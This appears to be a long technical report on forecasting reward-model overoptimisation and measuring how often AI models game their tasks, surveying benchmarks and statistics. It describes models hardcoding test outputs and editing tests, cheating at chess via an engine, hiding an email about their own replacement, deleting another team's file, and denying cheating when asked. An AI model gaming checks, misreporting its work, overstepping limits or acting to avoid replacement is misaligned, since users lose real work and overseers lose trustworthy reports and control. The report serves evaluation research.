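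The derivation assumes that optimisation multiplies each output's probability by e^(t × score), where a larger t means stronger optimisation. This reweighting gives the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence.

A developer would use PACE as follows:

1. Fix the proxy, the rating question, the kind of output, the planned method of selection, and the smallest gain worth having.
2. Collect at least two human ratings for each of perhaps 300 outputs, and score the same outputs with the proxy.
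3. Calculate A and B, then recalculate them on random resamples of the outputs to see how uncertain they are.
4. Score a batch of unrated outputs with the proxy to find the d of the planned method, and check that the method doesn't put nearly all its weight on a few outputs.
5. Go ahead only if d is within the tested range and the low end of the forecast is above the smallest useful gain.

Rating 300 outputs a second time takes 300 more judgments but makes B more reliable. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, a second expert rating cut the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043.

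SummEval also provides the figures needed to work out a forecast by hand. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy and human ratings of coherence as the target, the average of j × z is about 0.50, the average of j × z² is −0.153 and the average of z³ is −0.240. So A is √2 × 0.50, or 0.71, and B is −0.153 − ⅔ × 0.50 × (−0.240), or −0.073. At d = 0.10 the forecast is 0.71 × 0.316 − 0.073 × 0.10, or about 0.22 rating points. The B term lowers the forecast by less than 0.01 points, so the curve has hardly begun to bend.

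### How well the forecasts did

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They calculated A and B from 30% of the outputs, forecast the gain for the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. In most tests, one rater's scores were the proxy and the other raters' average score was the target. The table gives results at d = 0.10, in each data set's own rating units.

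| Outputs and proxy | Average actual gain | Average error of PACE | Average error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (SummEval), one human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries (SummEval), GPT-4o, averaged over four aspects of quality | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations (WMT), one human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories (OpenMEVA), one human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

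The errors are small next to the gains, but B made little difference for stories. More flexible methods, which fit a curve to the rated outputs, did about as well as PACE. B is also hard to estimate precisely, and between 25% and 53% of its intervals included zero, depending on the data set. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the forecast both with and without B in such cases.

In these tests, "optimising" meant giving more weight to existing outputs with high proxy scores. Nobody generated new outputs or trained a model. A d of 0.10 is also a very small amount of optimisation. Best-of-2 has a d of 0.19, which is already out of range. Returning the higher-scoring of two replies three times in four, and a random reply otherwise, gives a d of almost exactly 0.10.

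A negative B means that the gain is starting to level off, not that quality will collapse. The example with 1% exploits shows why nobody should extend the curve. Without the exploits, A would be 0.85 and B zero. With them, A is 0.63 and B is −0.54, so PACE does give a warning if the rated sample contains enough exploits. But the extended curve peaks at d = 0.33, whereas quality peaks at about 0.14 under the kind of optimisation that PACE assumes. Best-of-n peaks at about 1.2 in the same example, so a value of d means little without the method. A sample of 300 outputs also has a 5% chance of containing no exploits, in which case PACE would give no warning.

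Choi and colleagues ran one experiment that involved training, using DPO on a model with 3 billion parameters. A separate reward model, not used in training, took the place of human raters. At an average d of 0.04, the ideal reweighting of outputs would have gained 0.042 points, and the trained model gained 0.021. The errors they report imply a PACE forecast of about 0.038, so the actual gain was a little over half the forecast. A developer might sensibly halve the forecast before deciding whether training is worthwhile, though a single experiment without human raters is weak evidence for any exact discount.

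### A rule for when to stop

PACE can help someone decide whether to start optimising, but deciding when to stop requires human ratings during optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough and that the final system needs held-out human judgments. A workable rule is to increase optimisation strength in steps chosen in advance and keep each step only if human ratings clearly improve.

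Suppose a developer plans to try best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64. At each step, people rate replies to the same 400 prompts from 1 to 10, without knowing which setting produced them. If the difference between two replies to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin on the average difference is 1.96 × 2/√400, or about 0.2 points. The results might look like this:

| n | d | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Average human rating | Change from the last setting kept | Decision |
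|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | – | Start |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 6.6 | +0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | Keep and continue |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 6.9 | +0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | Keep and continue |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3 | 7.0 | +0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | Stop and use n = 16 |

The rating was still rising at n = 64, so the developer may have given up a small improvement. That is usually better than optimising too far. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, stopping at half the peak's √d gives 75% of the largest possible gain. Going to twice the peak's √d loses the whole gain, and going further makes the replies worse than the original model's.

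The same rule works for training, with saved copies of the model in place of values of n. The developer keeps the last copy that passed and discards later ones, however high their proxy scores. Retraining the reward model changes the proxy, so the comparison then starts again from the copy that passed. Ratings used to train the reward model can't be used for these checks. Between rounds of human rating, the developer can track the score from a second reward model trained on different data. If that score starts to fall, the next human check should come early.

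Raters should also flag any reply that looks like an exploit, because rare exploits may barely change the average rating. If one reply in 100 drops from a 10 to a 1, the average falls by only 0.09 points, less than half the margin of error in this example.

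## Designing a test that counts gaming

To measure how often a model games its instructions, an evaluator has to count the cases directly. The evaluator must first define what counts as gaming, then build tasks where it is both possible and detectable.

### What counts

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define gaming as behavior that is unintended and scores highly. A program that passes its tests by copying the expected outputs into a lookup table meets both conditions, while a real algorithm that fails the tests does not.

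A test that counts gaming only when it earns a high score misses failed attempts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. On problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code hardcoded expected outputs three times, and two of those submissions failed the visible tests. They don't affect a measure of how far gaming inflates a benchmark score, but a study of the model's behaviour should count them, so it has to examine failed submissions as well as passing ones.

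Honest misreadings and ambiguous instructions are harder to separate from gaming, because both can produce an unintended action that scores well.

| Explanation | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The model attempted the real task and scored badly | Read the attempt and look at its score |
| Honest misreading | The instruction was clear, but the model took it to mean something else | State the rule outright and run the task again |
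| Ambiguous instruction | Reasonable people would disagree about whether the action was allowed | Show the instruction to several people who don't know what the test is for |
| Gaming | The model scored well in a way that a clear instruction ruled out | Rule out the other three |

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that their tasks may contain ambiguities they missed, but they point out that on most tasks at least one model seldom exploits the loophole. This is decent evidence that a model can work out the intended reading, but not that every other reading is unreasonable.

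Even with clear instructions, the evaluator has to decide which behaviours count as gaming. Some programs in EvilGenie solved small inputs properly but printed a fixed answer for large ones, which was often right. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristic solutions and classify them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. On the problems with sound tests, Claude Code hardcoded answers 2.1% of the time and wrote heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time. Its exploit rate is therefore about 2% if heuristic solutions are excluded and about 23% if they are included, a choice that a reader could easily overlook.

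### The chess dispute

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a far stronger engine. The models entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to other files. Fortune (2025) reports that some of them cheated by asking Stockfish for moves or overwriting the game's files. A later version of Palisade's paper says that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often did this unprompted, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first had to be told that normal play wouldn't work.

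Critics objected that the instruction was ambiguous. It asked for a win, invited the model to look around, and didn't forbid editing files, which is normal at a command line. One critic compared the models to landscapers whom a homeowner tells to clear up "that mess". In this comparison, the landscapers are at fault if they demolish a white gazebo, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, the problem is the homeowner's instruction.

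Defenders replied that the boat in CoastRunners was said to be gaming its specification because it scored well in a way its designers hadn't intended, and nobody had asked whether it understood that it was supposed to finish the race. They could add that Palisade's instruction included the command for submitting moves.

The two sides are mostly defending different claims. The chess runs fit the two-part definition, since Palisade wanted the models to play chess and they won without doing so. But much of the interest in the result came from the further inference that a model that cheats at chess can't be trusted elsewhere. That inference holds only if the instruction was clear enough that breaking it reveals something about the model.

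*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tests how much the prompt's wording matters. Hoang repeated a newer chess experiment by Dean Valentine, in which the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short file that defined it as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or tools. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five.

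Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking a stated one, and that the original result may be a failure to infer. Astra had been trained to use tools, so it could plausibly have counted the available tools as part of its ability. Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objects that this offers little reassurance in practice. An experimenter can try phrasings until one works, but a user needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant.

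### What five games can show

Five games with the definition are enough to show that it changed Astra's behaviour. Astra played without the engine in all five of them and in no other game. If the definition had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 53,000.

Five games are not enough to show that the new rate is close to zero. If Astra still used the engine in 45% of such games, it would have a 5% chance of going five games without using it. The games also don't show why the file worked. It may have cleared up a real misunderstanding, or it may have signalled that the experimenter was watching for outside help.

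Hoang then tried 41 wordings in three games each and ran ten new games with each of the five most promising. The new games were a sensible precaution, because the best of 41 wordings over three games may just have been lucky. Three wordings that defined ability as reasoning led to no engine use in ten games each. Engine use occurred in one of ten games when "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability" in the prompt, and in three of ten with a definition that read "Your own knowledge". Differences this small could easily be chance.

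The gaming rate under the original prompt also varies. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* describes a separate pilot from September 2026 in which Astra, on a lower reasoning setting, used the opponent's engine in only 3 of 10 games. With a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity added, it did so in none of 10. On its own, this difference is weak evidence that the agreement helped, since a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in five.

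### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Test designers can avoid later arguments about intentions by stating the rule and making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two coding benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the written specification. The one-off version changes the expected output of one test, for instance from 2 to 3. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result, so no ordinary program can satisfy both. The prompt tells the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a flawed test. A model that passes must have broken these instructions, so the pass rate serves as the exploit rate.

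A language model wrote the changes to the tests, and some left the task solvable. For the 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real bugs in large projects, Zhong and colleagues ran every altered test on both the correct fix and the unfixed code. They discarded any test that either version passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do this for the 103 shorter puzzles from LiveCodeBench because those came without standard solutions.

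GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. In one case it passed a test that required a value to equal two different words by creating a value that counted as equal to any text. Other models counted how many times a test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call. Claude models mostly edited the tests.

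As in chess, the prompt's wording greatly affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict one. But ambiguity can't explain all the cheating, because o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt, and GPT-5's 54% rate on SWE-bench also came from a strict prompt. When the models could end a conflicting SWE-bench task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

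Passing the altered test is very strong evidence that the program violates the specification, but weaker evidence that the model knew it did. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop database code from using outdated option names. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both the old and new names were present. The model wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Gabor and colleagues add that correcting a test that is plainly wrong may be what a user would want, even though it breaks the instruction.

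The rates apply only when a model has no honest way to succeed, so they also don't carry over to ordinary work, where it usually has one.

### Exploits planted for a program to find

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) leave the task solvable and plant exploits whose use a program can detect. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, puts 21 text games inside a simulated file system. In single-player games, the exploit may be a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's source code. The bug in their Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one, which makes the puzzle much shorter. In two-player games, the model can find its opponent's instructions, or a file whose contents the system adds to what the opponent sees each turn. The program records a hack when the model reads the hidden file, exploits the bug or writes to the opponent's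 file.

This method needs no judge and gives the same result every time. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of trajectories contained at least one hack, where a trajectory is a run of consecutive games that the model remembers. Hack rates depended as much on the type of exploit as on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for exploiting bugs (8%) and the highest for tampering with the opponent's instructions (31.4%), so a benchmark with just one of these exploits would have ranked it either best or worst.

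The test shows with certainty what a model did, but not why. A model may open a file out of curiosity, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The program also counts reading the solution without using it, which wouldn't meet the two-part definition. Roth and colleagues deliberately left the standard prompt vague about what the model could do with the files, arguing that real instructions are vague too. The critics of the chess study would presumably object to this vagueness. In a separate experiment, prompts that explicitly forbade hacking lowered the rate for all five models tested but didn't bring it to zero.

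### Two conditions that differ only in the incentive

Some gaming can't be detected from a single run. An email assistant that advises its user to ignore a message may have rated the message unimportant. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore compare two versions of a scenario in which a coworker suggests that the user switch to a better assistant. In one version the suggestion is to replace the user's Slack assistant, and in the other it is to replace the email assistant, which is the model being tested. The exploit rate is how much more often the model advises the user to ignore the message in the second version.

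Another test uses the same logic with a customer service bot that must end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. The exploit rate is how much more often the bot leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. This pair is less well controlled than the emails, because an angry conversation differs from a friendly one in other ways. For example, the bot might leave out the link because asking a furious customer for feedback could make matters worse.

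A paired design estimates the rate of gaming but does not identify which runs were gaming, so nobody can pick out those transcripts to read. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also set negative differences to zero, which biases the rate slightly upward. Suppose a model hides 20% of messages in both versions, so that its true exploit rate is zero, and the evaluator runs each version 100 times. By chance, the observed difference will be positive about as often as it is negative, and replacing the negative results with zero leaves an average of about 2.3%. Reporting the difference with its sign, and an interval around it, avoids this bias.

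### Exploits that nobody planted

A test that counts only planted exploits will miss any that were already there, and there may be many. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and then exploit them for a high score. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, its exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

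The most damaging flaws were usually simple. Either the model worked in the same environment as the grader and could alter it, or the grader accepted results that the model could have changed. Patches blocked almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when the model and grader weren't properly separated. An audit like this shows which exploits are possible but doesn't measure how often models use them. It is most useful before the test begins, when the evaluator can still close accidental loopholes or add a detector for each one.

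### Checking the detectors

When neither the task nor a planted exploit shows whether a model gamed the test, the evaluator needs another detector. EvilGenie compares three and has people review what the detectors flagged.

| Detector | What it flags | Result of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Programs that pass the visible tests but fail at least one hidden test | Of 14 flagged, 7 were reward hacking, 3 were heuristic solutions and 4 were honest mistakes |
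| File-edit check | Any change to the test files, or their deletion | Of 6 flagged, 1 was reward hacking |
| GPT-5 as a judge | Programs that look like reward hacking or a heuristic shortcut | It missed 2 of 12 cases and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 |

The held-out tests and file-edit check cover three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, while the judge covers only Codex and Claude Code. Reviewers confirmed 14 cases of reward hacking across the three agents, and the held-out tests caught half of them. They missed programs that failed both the visible and held-out tests, as well as a few that passed both. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions to problems with sound tests also passed the held-out tests, because those tests didn't cover enough cases.

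The file-edit check mostly flagged Gemini for deleting the test files after its program had already passed them, apparently because it had been trained to clean up after itself. The one case that reviewers counted as hacking was debatable, because Gemini had changed the test script and removed its time limit, but the program it submitted was correct under the original script.

The judge did best. It takes little compute because it is given only the problem and the final program, not the tests. It missed two cases, both on a problem whose tests contained an error. Without the tests, it classified programs written to pass the faulty tests as ordinary mistakes.

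Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem's own rules. A program without hardcoded answers had little chance of passing some of these tests. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine problems and on only one of the other 145. Anyone building a test should look for such problems first, since they can account for most of the apparent gaming.

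Gabor and colleagues checked only a few of the runs that no detector flagged, so the miss rates they reported could be too low. Contest problems are also short, and judges do worse on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in runs that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. An evaluator should therefore test a detector on the kind of task it will be used on.

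### Correcting the count

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of gaming runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves alone. If both are known, the true rate is

(flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of runs. The true rate of gaming is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.03/0.77, which is about 3.9%.

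For example, about 39 of 1,000 runs involve gaming, and the detector flags 31 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 961 clean runs, or 29. Nearly half of the 60 flags are false because clean runs are so much more common that even a 3% error rate produces almost as many flags as the gaming does.

When gaming is rare, its estimated rate depends heavily on how often the judge flags clean runs. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5, used as a judge, wrongly flagged about 1% of clean runs and missed 16.7% of gaming. They note that METR, using the same judge on more complex tasks, found the same miss rate but a false-flag rate of 4.6%. If a judge flags 6% of runs, the corrected rate of gaming is 6.1% with the first pair of figures and 1.8% with the second. If the share of runs flagged is below the false-flag rate, the corrected rate is negative and the flags provide no evidence of gaming.

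Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If both were known exactly, 1,000 runs would give a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 5.8% around the 3.9% estimate. If the evaluator instead measured specificity on 200 clean runs and sensitivity on 50 gaming runs, the interval would widen to roughly 0.3% to 7.5%, mostly because of uncertainty in specificity.

Having people read all 60 flagged runs removes that problem. If they confirm 31, the evaluator divides by the sensitivity to get 31/0.80, or about 39 in 1,000, and doesn't need the specificity. The estimate still depends on the sensitivity, and would be 36 in 1,000 if the sensitivity were 0.87 and 62 in 1,000 if it were 0.50. Estimating the sensitivity requires known cases of gaming, such as passes on impossible tasks, or a careful reading of a random sample of runs that the detector did not flag.

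### Intervals, and runs that aren't independent

The Wilson interval introduced earlier also suits exploit rates, which are often close to zero. For an observed rate p in n runs, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 exploits in 100 runs this gives 2.8% to 12.5%. The textbook formula gives 1.3% to 10.7%, which is too low at both ends because a small observed rate leaves more room for error above it than below.

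Both formulas assume that the runs are independent. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model has to record sales and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. Each result comes from running a single prompt 100 times, which measures the model's rate on that prompt quite well but gives almost no information about its rate in a different sales scenario, or in the same scenario reworded. Rewording alone can change the rate greatly, as in the chess results, which ranged from 0 in 10 games to 20 in 20 as the wording changed.

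Statisticians call such data clustered. If each scenario has m runs, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, then n total runs give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 scenarios ten times each and finds 12 exploits in the 200 runs, or 6%. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 runs are equivalent to 200/5.5, or about 36, independent runs. The Wilson interval is then about 2% to 19%, compared with 3.5% to 10.2% if the evaluator ignores the clustering. Running 200 different scenarios once each would take the same number of runs and justify the narrower interval, but writing 200 good scenarios takes far more work.

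Runs can also be linked through the model's memory. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and found that a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Ten games from one such trajectory are closer to one observation than to ten, so Roth and colleagues count a trajectory once, however many hacks it contains. The rate then depends on the trajectory's length, because a model has more chances to start hacking in ten games than in three. Reports should therefore give the length alongside the rate.

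### When the count is zero

If a model never games in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its exploit rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For about 30 runs or more, this is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Runs without an exploit | Upper bound on the exploit rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

It takes about 300 clean runs to support a claim that gaming occurs in fewer than 1% of runs. An imperfect detector raises the upper bound on the gaming rate. With a sensitivity of 0.80, 100 runs without a flag give a bound of 3.0%/0.80, or about 3.7%. Clustering raises the bound further, because 300 runs of one scenario test only that scenario.

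The bound also applies to runs that a detector has cleared. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and someone reads 100 of the remaining 950 and finds no gaming. The detector could still have missed about 28 cases, more than half the number it flagged.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched their transcripts for statements that the situation might be a test. They found that such statements were very rare, though Gemini 2.5 Pro made one in the email scenario, and they treat the count as a lower bound. A model may recognise a test without saying so in its output, and most of the companies show outsiders only a summary of the model's reasoning or none at all.

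Anthropic faces the same limit, even with far better access to its own models. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, it drew its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being evaluated, but it says this falls far short of ruling out subtler awareness.

Awareness of being tested could raise or lower the exploit rate. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat a solution file beside a puzzle as part of the puzzle and use it, even if it would leave a similar file alone in ordinary use. Some prompts make the testing obvious. The chess prompt begins by announcing an evaluation, and ImpossibleBench's strict prompt tells the model to look out for flawed tests, which is close to stating what the benchmark measures.

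*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a drop could come from less gaming, better recognition of tests, or both, which complicates comparisons over time.

A partial check is to run the same scenario in two forms, one that announces an evaluation and one that resembles ordinary work as closely as possible, with real file names, a plausible history and no mention of scores. If the exploit rates differ, the announcement probably affects the model's behaviour, and the rate from the realistic form is the better guide to ordinary use. If they don't differ, being tested may not change the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised both forms as tests.

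## Rates found in 2025 and 2026 and what moves them

Exploit rates published in 2026 range from 0% to 62.8%, but the studies give models different tasks and count different things. Comparisons within one study are more informative because researchers can change the training, prompt or environment and keep the rest the same.

### Eight settings, five of them outside coding

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, several of which appeared earlier as examples of test design.

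| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the rating link more often for an angry customer than for a friendly one |
| Email assistant | Hiding a message about its own replacement more often than one about replacing another tool |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer because the prompt says it will earn the most points |
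| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt links to a high reward |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Programming, easy | Passing every test for a problem, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Programming, hard | The same, with harder problems |

Each programming result comes from 80 different problems. The model gets three attempts, and after each one it sees the expected output for every test and what its program returned. It can therefore easily find the output it would have to fake.

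Every frontier model gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Across models, gaming was most common on the easy programming problems, the multiple-choice questions that revealed the score, and the sales task.

The multiple-choice result is the most debatable of these, because a model that reads which answer earns the most points might take this as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that the multiple-choice questions are less realistic than the other settings, but the questions are easy to run and need so little skill that researchers can use them to compare weak models with strong ones.

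### Rates when an honest solution exists

In four of the eight settings (sales, data entry and the two programming ones), no honest answer meets the target. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead tests 13 models on jobs that they could do properly. The jobs are to process data and train a small model on it, trace a fault through logs, speed up a program, or rebuild lost records from several files. Each job has six steps, and the workspace contains shortcuts like those that real test set-ups often leave open. One step is to extract certain ID numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader that already listed the numbers, and copied them in two calls.

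Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no detected exploits. Four models had rates below 1%, including GPT-4o (0.9%) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.6%) came next, followed by OpenAI's reasoning models, from o1 at 6.8% to o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%.

Each rate comes from about 275 observations (240 single steps and 35 chains of steps), so a count of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. The smallest rates also don't fit the stated sample sizes. No job type can have more than 95 observations per model, so a single exploit would give a rate of at least 1%, but Thaman lists rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on the four job types. It is safest to read all of these rates as "close to zero".

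Thaman's detector applies fixed rules to a log of the model's commands and file accesses. Manual review confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged ones. By the rule of three, the detector could still have missed exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is higher than most of the models' measured rates.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts cases where models break the rules in its tests of hacking skill. In each task, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated computer system, within limits on how it may do so. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or doing something its rules forbid.

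In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that AISI had run each of five models 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates for the others were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 11% to 18% for GPT-5.4 and 6% to 11% for Mythos Preview. The highest and lowest rates therefore probably differ, but the order of neighbouring models could be due to chance.

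These figures include failed attempts. A language model flagged the attempts in the transcripts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the counts as lower bounds. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats.

When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a real misunderstanding. A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked. The two findings are compatible, since a model can reject a strategy in general and still defend its own use of it. Asking models whether they cheated is a poor way to count cheating, and reading their reasoning isn't enough either, because they often cheated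 without mentioning it there.

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

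GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4.0%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario, but Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

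Gray Swan has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents need securing, though it says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the instructions clearly ruled out each shortcut.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The studies differ in the tasks they give a model, how easy it is to cheat, and what they count. For comparison, the table includes a count from real use, which Zhang (2026) reported for the research organisation Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*.

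| Study | Task | Opportunity to game | What the detector counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Eight short scenarios | Half have no honest way to meet the target | Gamed outcomes, or the difference between two versions | All frontier models gamed in most settings |
| Thaman | Data and programming jobs | Exposed grader files and weak checks, alongside an honest solution | Suspicious file accesses, edits and fabricated results in the logs | 0% to 13.9% |
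| AISI | Finding a hidden string in a simulated system | Actions outside the task's limits | Attempts that a model monitor flags, including failures | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios based on ordinary work | Shortcuts that fool the scorer, defeat the goal or cross a boundary | Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Zhang | 8,600 real coding sessions | Whatever came up in the work | Severe cases of misrepresenting success | About 2% |

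Thaman's rules flag any access to the grader's files, even if the model then ignores them, and AISI counts failed attempts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use a two-part definition that excludes both. Detectors also miss cases at different rates. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its cheating figures reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

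So AISI's 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and Gray Swan's 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 don't show that the later model cheats half as often. Rankings carry over between tests somewhat better than rates do. Claude models had low rates in the eight settings and lower rates than OpenAI's models in AISI's tests. Grok 4 had the highest average in the eight settings, and Grok 4.7 had the second-highest rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI's models are an exception, since o3 was near the top of Thaman's list and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests.

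### Reasoning training raises the rate

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models to test whether training causes gaming. In each pair, developers made the second model from the first, mainly through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B.

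The second model gamed more than the first in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The OLMo pair had the smallest rise, probably because the first OLMo model had already learned from the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The next smallest rise was 56%, for DeepSeek.

Averaged over the models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. The average relative increase was 43% outside coding and 301%, or about fourfold, in the coding settings. All the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, so they may have learned to game similar problems during training. But some of the rise reflects greater skill. The earlier models often couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, particularly in data entry, so their rates understate their tendency to game. Nishimura-Gasparian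 and colleagues also can't tell how much of the rise comes from exploits that were rewarded in training and how much from the general style of reasoning learned there.

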